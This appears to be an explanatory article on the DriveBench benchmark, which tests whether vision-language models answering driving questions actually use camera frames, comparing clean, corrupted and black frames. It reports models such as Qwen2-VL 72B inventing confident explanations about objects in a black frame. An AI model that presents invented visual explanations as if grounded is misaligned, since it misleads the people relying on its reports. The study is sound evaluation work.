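# DriveBench and corrupted camera frames in driving question answering

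## What is driving question answering, and why test it with ruined or missing frames?

Driving question answering means answering written questions about a road scene from a car's camera frames, such as whether the van in front is moving, where a cyclist will go next, or how the car should respond. Researchers mostly test vision-language models (VLMs) on these questions, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced the DriveBench benchmark to test how much the answers depend on the frames. They compared a dozen models' scores on driving questions with clean, damaged and entirely black frames.

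Researchers have brought VLMs into driving in the hope that they will handle rare situations better and explain their decisions. A model trained only on driving recordings has seen few rare situations, whereas a VLM has already trained on billions of examples of images and text from the internet. Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *DriveLM*, expect this wider training to help in scenes that are new to the driving data but resemble something the VLM has already seen. They also point to EU rules that require explainability. Conventional driving software outputs boxes around objects and a planned path. A VLM can output a sentence saying that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is crossing, though this explanation is useful only if the pedestrian is in the frame.

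### From recorded drives to questions

DriveBench's frames come from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe two small electric cars that drove through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser range scanner). The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and the rear camera covers 110, so together the six images show the full circle around the car. The team hand-picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers and awkward manoeuvres. Annotators labelled two keyframes per second of recording. For question answering, a keyframe is one moment seen in six images. The average keyframe contains 20 vehicles and seven pedestrians. About a fifth of the keyframes show rain and about an eighth show night, so the clean recordings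 already include some poor visibility.

These recordings have labelled boxes but no questions. Sima and colleagues added the questions in DriveLM. People with driving experience chose 4,871 keyframes from the video clips and marked the objects that mattered to the ego vehicle, the car that carries the cameras and whose driving the questions concern. They also answered questions from templates that five domain experts had written. Software generated some of the perception answers from the existing labels. DriveLM has about 91 questions and answers per keyframe.

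The questions follow the stages of a driving decision. Perception questions are about what is there and how it is moving, and prediction questions are about what it will do next. Planning questions are about what the ego vehicle could safely do, and behaviour questions are about how fast it will go and which way it will steer. DriveLM links the questions so that an answer at one stage can serve as context for the next. For one object in the front camera, the sample answers give its moving status as "Going ahead" and its future state as "Keep going straight". The planning answer is to slow gradually without braking, to keep a safe distance. The behaviour answers come from the path the ego vehicle actually drove, with speed and steering each sorted into five grades.

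It is unclear whether the written answers help a car drive. Sima and colleagues trained a VLM to work through the questions and then output a path, and tested it without further training on recordings from Waymo, another source of driving data. The mean distance between its planned points and the driven ones was 2.63, against 4.16 for a single-frame version of UniAD, a model built specifically for driving. This supports the hope that the approach helps in unfamiliar situations. But the same VLM, trained to output paths with no questions at all, reached 2.78. On nuScenes, the question-answering system planned better when it skipped the perception, prediction and planning answers (1.39) than when it used all of them (1.74). The answers did help it judge speed on the Waymo recordings, where accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. A model can evidently plan a decent path while its answers contribute little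 to it, which is a reason to check the answers separately.

When a keyframe contains 20 vehicles, a written question has to specify which one it is about. DriveLM does this with a tag that gives an identifier, the name of a camera and the position of the object's centre in that camera's image. One of DriveBench's multiple-choice questions is "What is the moving status of object `<c2,CAM_BACK,0.5443,0.5639>`?", with the options turn left, going ahead and turn right. The decimals are fractions of the image's width and height, measured from the top left corner, so the object is slightly right of centre and a little below the middle of the rear view. The correct answer is "Going ahead", which a person might guess from the tag alone, since a vehicle in that position is usually following along the same road.

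Xie and colleagues gave this question to Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model from Alibaba, once with the image and once with a black frame. With the image, the model chose "Going ahead" and explained that the car was in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, even though the camera points backwards. With the black frame, the model again chose "Going ahead" and described an object in the centre of the image with no visible sign of turning. A second language model graded each response 75 out of 100.

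### What a correct answer leaves open

An answer is visually grounded if it depends on what the image shows. If the following car were turning left instead and the question stayed the same, a grounded answer would change. One correct answer to one image cannot establish grounding, because the model may have learned which answer is usually correct or worked from the wording of the question, as is possible in the rear-view example.

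A model can score well on some driving questions without using the camera images. Xie and colleagues found that "Going Ahead" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of DriveLM's behaviour questions, so a program that always gave that answer would score about 78.6%. This is the constant-answer baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most frequent correct answer, called the majority answer. A score of 79% on these questions is therefore no evidence that a model uses the images.

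The wording of the question can add to this. Write P(a) for the share of questions whose correct answer is a, and P(a | q) for the same share among questions worded as q. Then

$$\max_a P(a) \;\le\; \sum_q P(q)\,\max_a P(a \mid q)$$

The left side is the constant-answer baseline, and the right side is the best accuracy a model can reach from the question alone, without images. Balancing the answers across a whole dataset lowers the left side but may leave the right side high. For example, if cars in the middle of the rear camera nearly always go ahead and cars at the edge of a side camera often turn, a model can use the tags to guess better than the baseline even when the overall mix of answers is balanced. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to make the answers more balanced, but this addresses only the overall mix.

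Two checks help show whether a model is using the image or guessing. In the first, the experimenter degrades the image, with synthetic fog or motion blur for example, and sees whether the model's score drops. People also have to answer some of the same questions, to confirm that the damage hides something relevant. But if the score holds steady, the model could be good at seeing through the damage, or it could have not been relying on the image in the first place.

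The second check, removing the image, settles much of this, since even a robust model can't get information about the scene from a black frame. The score without an image then needs to be compared with the score with the image and with the constant-answer baseline. Suppose that baseline is 50%, because the most common answer is correct for half of the questions. A model that scores 80% with clean frames and 50% with black ones gets something from the image. A model that scores 60% in both cases gains ten points from clues in the text, and the image adds nothing to its total. A model that scores 50% in both cases may be giving the same answer to every question, which can be checked by looking at its answers.

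Neither check is conclusive. A model's score can stay the same without images even if it uses them, because they may lead it to correct some guesses and spoil as many others. A drop in the score is ambiguous too. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares LLaVA, a VLM, with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on exam questions that need no picture. Given the same text and no image, LLaVA did consistently worse. A missing image can therefore impair a VLM even when the image isn't needed, so part of a drop without images may not come from lost information. DriveBench supplies black images rather than no images, so the size of this effect could be different there.

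Researchers have tested visual question answering without images almost since the field began. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) told question writers to ask only questions that required the image, and used guesses from people who had not seen it as plausible wrong options. In the same month, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported that a model that ignored the image got 17.15% of answers right on an early dataset, compared with 19.43% for the best model that used it. People guessing without the images got 7.86%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, then measured how well answering without the image worked on the larger VQA dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. Over the whole dataset, always answering "yes" scored 27.38%, a model that read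 only the question scored 48.21%, and a similar model that also received the image scored 54.40%. To reduce the problem, they matched as many questions as possible with a second, similar image that had a different correct answer, so that a model that ignored the images would get at least one of the two wrong.

The control is still in use, and its results vary greatly with the questions. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish-language evaluation, removes the image and leaves the prompt unchanged. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered between 40% and 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and between 5% and 9% without it, so it is possible to write questions that need the picture. By contrast, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five commercially hosted models was right without the image on 2,190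 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. That count makes guessing look more successful than it is, as the paper warns for its yes/no and multiple-choice items. At least one of five independent random guessers would get a four-option question right about 76% of the time. Comparison with a baseline matters most when there are few options, and DriveBench's perception question about moving objects has three.

### The question behind DriveBench

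Xie, Kong and their six co-authors work at the University of California, Irvine, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and universities in Singapore and Hong Kong. One of them, Chonghao Sima, is also the first author of DriveLM, so DriveBench is partly a re-examination of a dataset by one of its creators. They posted the preprint in January 2025. A revised version, which appeared in October 2025 at ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, added a method that uses a VLM to help choose image-restoration tools.

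DriveBench addresses the question "Are existing VLMs capable of providing reliable explanations grounded on visual cues for driving?" In the work it responds to, researchers had often assumed that they are, and had counted this as an advantage over driving models that cannot explain themselves. DriveBench tests answers in words rather than planned paths because the usual test of a path has a similar weakness. That test compares the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording, and Sima and colleagues had noted that the ego vehicle's recent motion is enough to achieve a low error on existing benchmarks.

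The DriveBench paper reports that vision-language models often give plausible answers based on general knowledge or the text of the question, especially when frames are degraded or missing, and that unbalanced datasets and weak scoring methods hide this. It also reports that the models can recognise damaged images to some extent, but acknowledge the damage only when a prompt mentions it.

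## How were DriveBench's questions chosen, and what do they ask?

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from 200 of DriveLM's 4,871 keyframes and kept about six questions per keyframe, compared with about 91 in DriveLM. This selection affects every later comparison because it determines how often the majority answer is correct and how many questions require looking closely at the image.

### The headline counts

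Xie and colleagues report that DriveBench has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs in 17 settings. The 200 keyframes each have images from six cameras, and each of these 1,200 images comes in 16 versions, one clean and 15 with a corruption such as fog or motion blur, for a total of 19,200. The seventeenth setting is the text-only condition, which doesn't add to the image count because all its frames are black.

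The question count combines two sets. The core set has 1,261 questions about the road scene. The other, which Xie and colleagues call the robustness dataset, tests corruption awareness, a model's ability to tell whether or how its images are degraded. In this set, 4,000 questions ask the model to recognise the corruption and 3,000 ask it to describe the degraded scene. The remaining 12,273 are perception, prediction and planning questions that mention the corruption. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the new questions from the original ones.

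These numbers add up to 19,273, but the total printed beside them is 19,237, probably because two digits were swapped. The headline figure of 20,498 adds 1,261 to the printed total, so it should probably be 20,534. The error matters little because the main comparison doesn't use the robustness set.

All the main scores for clean, corrupted and black frames come from the 1,261 core questions, which each model answers in all 17 settings. That makes 21,437 answers per model, but they concern only 200 moments of driving. Asking the same question under 15 corruptions shows how the answer varies with image quality but doesn't add new road scenes.

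There is a smaller discrepancy in the number of planning questions in the core set. Xie and colleagues write that each keyframe has four, but their table lists 600, which is three per keyframe. Four per keyframe would bring the total number of questions to 1,461, the number in the text of the preprint's appendix. The tables in both versions and the captions of the results have 1,261, so 1,261 is probably right.

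### What the four tasks ask

DriveBench uses four of DriveLM's stages and leaves out the last one, in which a model outputs a path.

| Task | Format | Questions | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Multiple-choice | 200 | What is the moving status of this object? |
| Perception | Open-ended | 200 | What are the important objects in the current scene? |
| Prediction | Open-ended | 61 | Which object should the ego vehicle notice first, and what should it do? |
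| Planning | Open-ended | 600 | What actions could the ego vehicle take based on this object? |
| Behaviour | Multiple-choice | 200 | Predict the behaviour of the ego vehicle. |

Of the two perception questions, the multiple-choice one points to a single object, while the open-ended one requires the model to choose which objects matter. For one keyframe, the reference answer to the open-ended question lists a black pickup truck behind the car, a white truck to the front right, a yellow truck in front and a black SUV behind. An average keyframe has 20 vehicles, so a model can name one that is present but that the annotators did not select.

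Xie and colleagues define prediction as anticipating how objects will move, but their sample question also requires perception and planning. The model has to name the objects that the ego vehicle should notice first, second and third on the way to its next position, and give the state of each and a suitable response. Given clean frames, Qwen2-VL 72B named a black SUV, a white van and a white car, all parked to the front right, and recommended keeping the same speed for each. This answer describes the scene and proposes a plan but forecasts little, so a low score on this task could come from poor perception or poor planning.

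There are only 61 prediction questions because many keyframes have none. How much such a small set can show depends on how unevenly the answers change between two conditions. If the change in score from clean to black frames has a standard deviation of *s* across *n* questions, the standard error of the average change is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose that *s* is 25 points on the 100-point scale. With the 61 prediction questions, the standard error is 3.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about six points either way. With the 600 planning questions, the interval extends about two points either way, or somewhat more in practice, because three questions share each keyframe and their scores may rise and fall together. The prediction task is therefore large enough to detect a drop of 20 or 40 points, but not a drop of two. It is also too small to divide by type of scene. If an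 eighth of its questions concerned night driving, as in nuScenes overall, there would be about eight of them.

Some planning questions ask which actions are safe in the scene as a whole, and some ask which actions could lead to a collision with a given object. Others ask what the ego vehicle could do about an object, why, and with what probability. One reference answer to this last kind of question gives the action as keeping the same speed, the reason as the absence of a safety issue, and the probability as high. That answer would be reasonable in many road scenes, and so would a model's advice to keep a safe distance or signal before turning.

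Planning questions, which ask for advice on what to do, make up 48% of the core questions, and prediction questions make up under 5%. In their charts comparing the models, Xie and colleagues average each model's scores over all 1,261 questions for each corruption, so planning counts for nearly half of each average and prediction hardly affects it.

The behaviour question has four options, each of which combines steering with speed, such as steering slightly left and driving fast. A model therefore has to infer the ego vehicle's speed from a still image. Xie and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tended to predict fast driving when they added motion blur, as if the blur were evidence of speed.

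### Making the answers less uniform

The behaviour labels in DriveLM are heavily skewed towards going straight. Xie and colleagues counted the ego vehicle doing so in 3,211 of the 4,072 training keyframes and 628 of the 799 validation keyframes (78.6%).

A constant answer would score that much only if the question were solely about steering. A complete answer also includes a speed, and the most common combination in the validation set, straight and fast, is correct for 189 of the 799 keyframes, or 24%. A model that always picks going straight still has to choose among the options when several of the four include going straight.

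The skew helps a guesser more on the perception questions, where the direction of movement is the whole answer. "Going ahead" dominates both parts of DriveLM here too, and Xie and colleagues report that such simple answers can be over 90% accurate on questions about motion. They found a similar pattern in BDD-X, another dataset that pairs driving with language, where most of the car's actions are stopping or going ahead.

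Xie and colleagues chose DriveBench's keyframes to give a more even mix of answers than DriveLM has. "Going ahead" is correct for half of the 200 multiple-choice perception questions, and left and right turns share the other half. Labels that were rare in DriveLM, such as backing up and reverse parking, no longer appear. Always answering "going ahead" would therefore score 50%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three options.

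The behaviour questions are still uneven. A grid in the supplement counts the correct answers by steering and speed, and "going straight" accounts for 115 of the 206 entries, or 56%. The task has only 200 questions, which leaves six entries unexplained, but removing any six would keep the share between 54.5% and 57.5%. The most common complete answer is now going straight while not moving, meaning the car is stationary, with 35 entries or 17%.

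Xie and colleagues deliberately kept the common answers most frequent, because cars do mostly go straight. The result is a compromise between an even split, where always giving the same answer would score no better than chance, and the original mix, which would show how often a model is right in ordinary traffic. DriveBench has far more turning vehicles than a normal drive, so its accuracy figures do not estimate how often a model would be right on the road.

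### The hard cases left out

Xie and colleagues ran GPT-4o on DriveLM, examined its mistakes, and excluded questions that were hard to answer from the frame alone. In one image, only the turn signal shows that a black sedan is turning left. Other questions depend on a long stretch of earlier video. In some images, another vehicle overlaps or hides the target, so a pair of coordinates doesn't make clear which vehicle the question is about.

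This is worth doing because a model has to guess when the frame doesn't contain the answer, so it will score about the same with or without the frame. Enough questions like that would produce nearly equal scores even for a model that made full use of its images.

The two versions of the paper describe the selection differently. In the preprint, Xie and colleagues say that it "prioritizes instances that GPT-4o can correctly interpret", and they treat a correct answer from GPT-4o as a sign that one frame is enough. They kept some questions that GPT-4o got wrong but people could answer. In one of these, a pedestrian is walking straight ahead, but GPT-4o chose "Turn left" because the person was moving towards the left side of the picture. The ICCV version describes the excluded cases as outliers that confuse even people at first glance, and it no longer mentions preferring questions that GPT-4o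 can interpret. Both versions show GPT-4o failing on a question that needs several frames, so neither filter removed every such question.

Selecting questions by GPT-4o's success could favor GPT-4o over the other models, because it removes questions that GPT-4o gets wrong but keeps those that only the other models get wrong. The advantage looks small, though. With clean frames, GPT-4o answered 59% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly and Qwen2-VL 72B answered 60%. If the filter had been strict, GPT-4o would have scored close to 100%.

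It could also distort the comparison between clean and black frames. Suppose GPT-4o answers 40 of 100 questions correctly both with and without the image, 20 only with it, 10 only without it, and 30 in neither case. It scores 60% with clean frames and 50% with black ones. Now remove half of the questions it got wrong with the image, 5 from the group of 10 and 15 from the group of 30. On the remaining 80, it scores 75% with clean frames and 56% with black ones, so the gap grows from 10 points to 19. A preference for questions that GPT-4o answers correctly would therefore make the model look more dependent on the image, so it can't explain why GPT-4o's scores barely change when the frames go black.

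The kind of question removed could have the opposite effect. All four excluded cases that Xie and colleagues illustrate show turning vehicles, and GPT-4o answered "Going ahead" for three of them. A model can detect a lit turn signal only from the image, and the majority answer is wrong whenever the vehicle turns as signaled. Without such questions, a model that notices fine detail has fewer chances to outscore one that guesses. Xie and colleagues say they wanted to concentrate on average cases, which is reasonable for a first test of grounding but leaves out some of the subtle situations in which a driver most needs to look carefully.

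### The models and their instructions

DriveBench tests 12 models, counting each size separately, and all predate the January 2025 preprint. The only commercial one is GPT-4o. Nine are open models for general use: LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion, InternVL2 with 8 billion, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion each, Oryx with 7 billion, and Qwen2-VL with 7 and with 72 billion. The other two, DriveLM-Agent and Nvidia's Dolphins, have 7 billion parameters each and had further training on driving data.

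DriveBench's version of DriveLM-Agent differs from the model in the original DriveLM experiments. Sima and colleagues built theirs on the VLM BLIP-2, whereas Xie and colleagues started from LLaMA-Adapter-V2 and trained it for four passes over DriveLM's nuScenes questions. They also took DriveBench's 200 keyframes from the training part of that dataset. Unless they held those keyframes back, DriveLM-Agent had already trained on the questions it was tested on and their correct answers. It had also trained on the original mix of questions, in which "Going ahead" is nearly always right, and a habit of choosing that answer would lower its score on the rebalanced questions. Its scores are therefore hard to compare with those of the other 11 models. Dolphins had trained on recordings from a different dataset, BDD, and Xie and colleagues report that it had great difficulty with the nuScenes questions.

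By default, every model receives the same system prompt before the question. It describes the model as a driving assistant, says that there are up to six camera images, lists their order and explains the coordinates. It tells the model to use "the images and coordinate information" in its answer and to explain its choice in multiple-choice questions, so that a second language model can grade the explanation too. The prompt has no instruction for unusable images, and the perception question offers three directions but no "cannot tell" option. A model that receives a black frame has therefore been told to expect a picture, choose a direction and justify it. A VLM that is fit for driving should still report the problem, but the prompt makes an invented explanation more likely.

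Xie and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. They set both temperature and top-p, which control how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.2. A temperature of 0.2 raises every token's probability to the fifth power before rescaling, which favours the most likely token. Top-p then restricts the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 20%, which is often a single token.

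Suppose a model gives "Going ahead" a probability of 60% and "Turn left" 40%. The temperature changes this to about 88% and 12%, and top-p leaves only "Going ahead", so the model would give that answer practically every time. If fog in the image lowered the original 60% to 52%, the model would still give the same answer, and its accuracy would not change. These settings make the results easy to repeat, but they hide any influence of the image that is too weak to change the leading option. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that a model ignored the image than an unchanged probability would be.

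By default, the models receive images from a single moment, with no earlier frames. If a question concerns only one camera, they receive that camera's image without the other five views, even in the clean condition. The model therefore has to determine from one still image whether the car in the rear camera is turning or going ahead.

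## What do the corrupted, dropped and text-only conditions take away?

A steady score on damaged images means little unless the damage hides something needed to answer the question. DriveBench's 15 corruptions differ greatly in how much they hide. Some dim or streak the whole scene but can leave the vehicles recognisable, and two turn camera images completely black.

### The 15 corruptions

Xie and colleagues sort the corruptions into five groups. Each corruption is a software edit to the recorded frame, so the road scene and the correct answer stay the same.

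| Group | Corruption | What the software does to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Brightness | Raises the pixel values |
| | Dark | Lowers the brightness along a gamma curve, then adds Poisson and Gaussian noise |
| | Snow | Blends in random noise, blurred to look like falling snow |
| | Fog | Blends in a layer of fractal noise, a cloudy pattern with large and small patches |
| | Rain | Adds streaks made from blurred lines |
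| External disturbance | Water Splash | Overlays transparent round droplets, then blurs |
| | Lens Obstacle | Mixes blurred and sharp regions, using a randomly placed ellipse |
| Sensor failure | Camera Crash | Replaces the images from certain cameras with black |
| | Frame Lost | Replaces randomly chosen images with black |
| | Saturate | Makes the colours stronger or weaker |
| Motion blur | Motion Blur | Smears the image along a straight line |
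| | Zoom Blur | Smears the image towards or away from its centre |
| Transmission error | Bit Error | Adds random errors to the bits of the image data |
| | Color Quantization | Reduces the number of colours |
| | H.265 Compression | Compresses the image heavily with a video format |

Dark lowers the brightness with a gamma curve and adds Poisson and Gaussian noise. The gamma curve raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power. With a power of 2, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and a shadow of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so detail in the shadows disappears first. The Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of light. A pixel that collects *N* particles of light on average varies by about √*N*, which is 10% of the signal when *N* is 100 but 50% when *N* is 4. The Gaussian noise imitates noise from the camera's electronics. Brightening the picture afterwards would amplify the noise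 along with the scene.

Fog and Snow blend a layer into the frame. If the layer has weight *a*, the contrast between a vehicle and the road behind it falls to 1 − *a* times its original value, and the layer's own patches make the remaining contrast harder to see. Color Quantization merges similar colours into one, and later processing cannot recover the difference.

Lens Obstacle blurs a randomly placed ellipse, so it may miss the object in the question. If the ellipse covers a quarter of the image and the object is equally likely to be anywhere, the object stays sharp in about three questions in four. A model can keep its score on those questions by using the image normally.

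### Eight corruptions from RoboBEV, at an unstated strength

Eight of the corruptions (Brightness, Dark, Snow, Fog, Motion Blur, Color Quantization, Camera Crash and Frame Lost) come from RoboBEV, a benchmark for software that reconstructs a car's surroundings as seen from above. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe RoboBEV in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, and five of those researchers also worked on DriveBench. The DriveBench team also credits the benchmarks Robo3D and RoboDepth, and a 2021 study by Yi and colleagues, for the full set of 15 corruptions.

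RoboBEV has three levels of each corruption. These are the settings for four of them:

| Corruption | Setting | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Brightness scale factor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Motion Blur | Radius and spread of the blur | 15, 5 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
| Camera Crash | Black cameras out of six | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Frame Lost | Probability that an image goes black | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |

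The RoboBEV team chose three levels of corruption that would not destroy performance entirely. This suits a benchmark for ranking detectors, which can't rank them if they all fail. *RESBev* (2026), which proposes a way to make such detectors more robust, still uses the three levels for much the same reason. A test of visual grounding, however, works best when the damage is bad enough to hide the answer.

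It is unclear which severity levels DriveBench uses. Xie and colleagues write that severity controls the blur, the number of colours and the amount of compression, but they don't give a level for any of the 15 corruptions. The published data doesn't include the levels either. For example, the fog file in drive-bench's *arena*, the benchmark's dataset page, is just called fog.json. RoboBEV's images can't be used to look up the levels, because they come from the validation part of nuScenes and DriveBench's keyframes come from the training part. The total of 19,200 images is only enough for one version of each corrupted image, so DriveBench cannot show whether a model that performs consistently in its fog would also do so in thicker fog.

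### Camera Crash and Frame Lost

Camera Crash and Frame Lost both replace camera views with black images. Xie and colleagues designed them in RoboBEV for software that combines consecutive frames. There, Camera Crash removes every image from an affected camera, while Frame Lost removes images at random. DriveBench normally shows a single moment, so the two conditions differ only in how the views to black out are chosen.

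At RoboBEV's hard level, Camera Crash blackens exactly five of the six views. Frame Lost blackens each view with a probability of 5/6, so it also blackens five on average. But if the software decides whether to blacken each view independently, all six go black in (5/6)⁶, or 33%, of keyframes. For those keyframes, Frame Lost is the same as the text-only condition.

When a question comes with all six views, a blacked-out camera removes a sector of the surroundings that the other cameras mostly don't cover. The six fields of view add up to 460 degrees, so at most 100 of the 360 degrees around the car appear in more than one image. How much this matters depends on the question. If the question is whether the ego vehicle is turning, losing the rear camera matters little compared with losing the front one.

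The multiple-choice perception questions are different because each concerns one object, and the model receives only the view from that object's camera. That image is either intact or completely black. Camera Crash therefore produces a mixture of clean questions and text-only questions, and no question in the mixture has a partly damaged input. If *d* is the share of questions with a black image, the expected accuracy is

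$$A_{\text{crash}} = (1-d)\,A_{\text{clean}} + d\,A_{\text{black}}$$

The same holds for Frame Lost with its own value of *d*. Rearranging the equation gives a rough estimate of how many images went black. Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy was 60% with clean frames, 23.5% with black ones, 39% under Camera Crash and 29.5% under Frame Lost. These figures imply that 58% of the images were black under Camera Crash and 84% under Frame Lost. Phi-3's accuracies imply 59% and 84%. The Frame Lost figure is close to RoboBEV's hard level (83%), and the Camera Crash figure is closest to the moderate level (67%). This is only a hint, though, because InternVL2's accuracies imply just 18% for Camera Crash.

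If the estimate for Frame Lost is right, a model's perception accuracy in that condition mostly repeats its text-only result and is weak evidence of how well the model copes with partial information.

### Black pixels, absent images and zeroed features

Xie and colleagues supply fully black frames in the text-only condition, although one of their tables labels it "No Image". The difference matters because a VLM's encoder still turns each black frame into lists of numbers, called visual features, which the language model processes together with the words of the question.

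When the camera image is black, the encoder still gives the language model features that are generally not zero. Software usually subtracts an average brightness from the pixels first, so black enters the encoder as a negative number, and the encoder also adds constants of its own. The language model therefore receives features that represent a black picture. It could use them to report that the camera has failed, or it could mistake the picture for a night scene.

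Leaving the images out gives the language model no visual features. The prompt is shorter, and a model might answer that there is no image attached. Zeroing the features keeps the places for the image in the input but fills them with zeros. The encoder would hardly ever produce these, so such input probably never appeared in the language model's training, and the model's response is hard to predict. On the original DriveLM perception questions, DriveLM-Agent scored 65% with zeroed pixels and 91% with zeroed features, so the two are not interchangeable.

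RoboBEV had already used black images to represent a missing camera. Xie and colleagues set every pixel to zero when they tested software that combines cameras with lidar.

Black frames are useful because they are the same for every question. If a model answers "Turn left" for one object and "Going ahead" for another, and both questions come with the same black image, the difference must come from the text, apart from any randomness in the model's output. But an entirely black picture is an unusual input and may itself lower a model's score. An experimenter could avoid this by substituting clean frames from a different drive, which look normal but are unrelated to the question. A model that relied on those frames would describe the wrong scene, however, and could score worse than one that guessed. None of DriveBench's 17 settings uses substituted frames.

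### The human check

Xie and colleagues had people answer some of the multiple-choice questions, using 15 of the 200 keyframes for each condition. Their interface showed a single view when a question concerned only one camera. They do not report how many people took part, but every accuracy in their detailed results is a multiple of 1/15, which is consistent with one human answer per question.

Each question therefore accounts for 6.7 percentage points. The table groups the perception results by number of correct answers and gives a 95% interval for each group, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

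| Condition | Correct out of 15 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 93.3% | 70–99% |
| Brightness, Snow, Rain, Camera Crash, Motion Blur | 12 | 80.0% | 55–93% |
| Water Splash | 11 | 73.3% | 48–89% |
| Lens Obstacle | 10 | 66.7% | 42–85% |
| Bit Error | 9 | 60.0% | 36–80% |
| Dark, H.265 Compression | 8 | 53.3% | 30–75% |
| Saturate, Color Quantization | 7 | 46.7% | 25–70% |
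| Frame Lost, Zoom Blur | 6 | 40.0% | 20–64% |
| Fog | 5 | 33.3% | 15–58% |

The clean result shows that the image usually contains the answer. Across all 15 corruptions, people answered 137 of 225 questions correctly, or 61%, so on average the corruptions hide relevant information. The evidence for individual corruptions is much weaker. People got only two fewer answers right in snow than with clean frames, which could easily be chance. The intervals for Fog, Frame Lost and Zoom Blur lie clearly below the clean one, but they are too wide to rank the three.

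The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because the conditions mostly used different keyframes. Xie and colleagues made keyframes less likely to repeat under another corruption, so that people couldn't recognise a scene from a clearer version. This was sensible, but the fog questions may have been harder than the snow questions even before the images were corrupted. Some keyframes still had to repeat, since 16 conditions with 15 keyframes each require 240 and the benchmark has only 200.

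Snow hurts conventional object detectors more than fog does, the opposite of the pattern in people. On RoboBEV's images, the detector DETR3D fell from 43.4 to 17.2 on nuScenes' detection score in snow but only to 40.5 in fog. The tasks may explain the difference, since a detector has to locate every object precisely and the people only had to say which way one object was moving. DriveBench's fog could also be thicker than RoboBEV's, or the 15 fog questions could have been unusually hard, but the human sample is too small to tell.

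The check shows very little about behaviour questions. People answered 10 of 15 correctly with clean frames and 123 of 225 (55%) with corrupted ones, a gap well within the uncertainty of the clean score. With rain-corrupted frames they answered 11 correctly, one more than with clean frames. The main paper gives the clean accuracy as 69.5%, but the supplement's detailed results give 66.7%, which matches 10 of 15.

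Another problem with comparing people and models is that they may guess differently. In fog, people's scores matched random guessing among three options. They may not have known that "Going ahead" is correct for half of the questions. A model that always gives this answer scores higher than people did in fog without seeing any better.

DriveBench has no human text-only score, which would have helped separate guessing from seeing. Xie and colleagues could have shown people the camera name and coordinates with a black frame, much as Agrawal and colleagues collected guesses from people who hadn't seen the picture. If people had also scored 60% that way, the models' text-only scores would look like ordinary good guessing.

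### Simulated damage and real roads

Realism matters little for the basic test of whether a model's answers are grounded in the image. An unnatural-looking corruption still works if it hides the object, and a black frame hides it completely. Realism matters much more for claims about how a model would behave in real fog or rain. *RoboBEV* (2023), the first paper on that benchmark, acknowledges that its eight corruptions cannot cover all the conditions a car might meet.

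Fog is a good example of the difference. In real fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls with its distance *d*:

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

If β, the density of the fog, is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light arrives from a car 10 metres away and 14% from a car 100 metres away. DriveBench's fog is a noise layer over the whole picture, and Xie and colleagues mention no adjustment for distance. If there is none, the layer can hide a pedestrian just in front of the camera as thoroughly as a distant truck, whereas real fog would usually leave the pedestrian easier to see.

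Real bad weather and darkness also change the scene itself. Drivers turn on their headlights at night, wet roads reflect them, and traffic slows down. A darkened daytime frame lacks these clues, which a model would have on a real night drive. The nuScenes recordings include real rain and night driving, so researchers could compare simulated conditions with natural ones. However, a set of 200 keyframes would contain only about 40 rainy ones and 25 night ones if it followed the dataset's proportions.

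DriveBench's corruption tests use single frames, so models also lose the help that earlier frames could give. A car's cameras record continuously, and software can use an earlier image to fill in a missing frame. Snowflakes and rain streaks move between frames, so what they hide at one moment is often visible at the next. In RoboBEV, Xie and colleagues found that making extensive use of earlier frames made detectors considerably more robust. The DriveBench team ran one test with earlier frames, but only with clean and black images, because generating 15 corruptions for every earlier frame would have taken a lot of resources.

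## How are the answers scored, and can the score detect an invented answer?

For multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues report accuracy and a GPT score, a mark from 0 to 100 that a second language model assigns. For open-ended questions, they report the GPT score and two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE-L. They base most of their conclusions on the GPT score.

All four measures use only text. If a model writes the same sentence about a clear frame and a black one, the two answers can't be distinguished by their text. A score can therefore reveal an invented answer only if the model words it differently from its answer about the clear frame and the difference lowers the score.

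Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model chose the correct option. It doesn't measure the explanation, so Qwen2-VL 72B's answer about the car in the rear camera counts as correct even though the model placed that car ahead of the ego vehicle.

### Counting shared words

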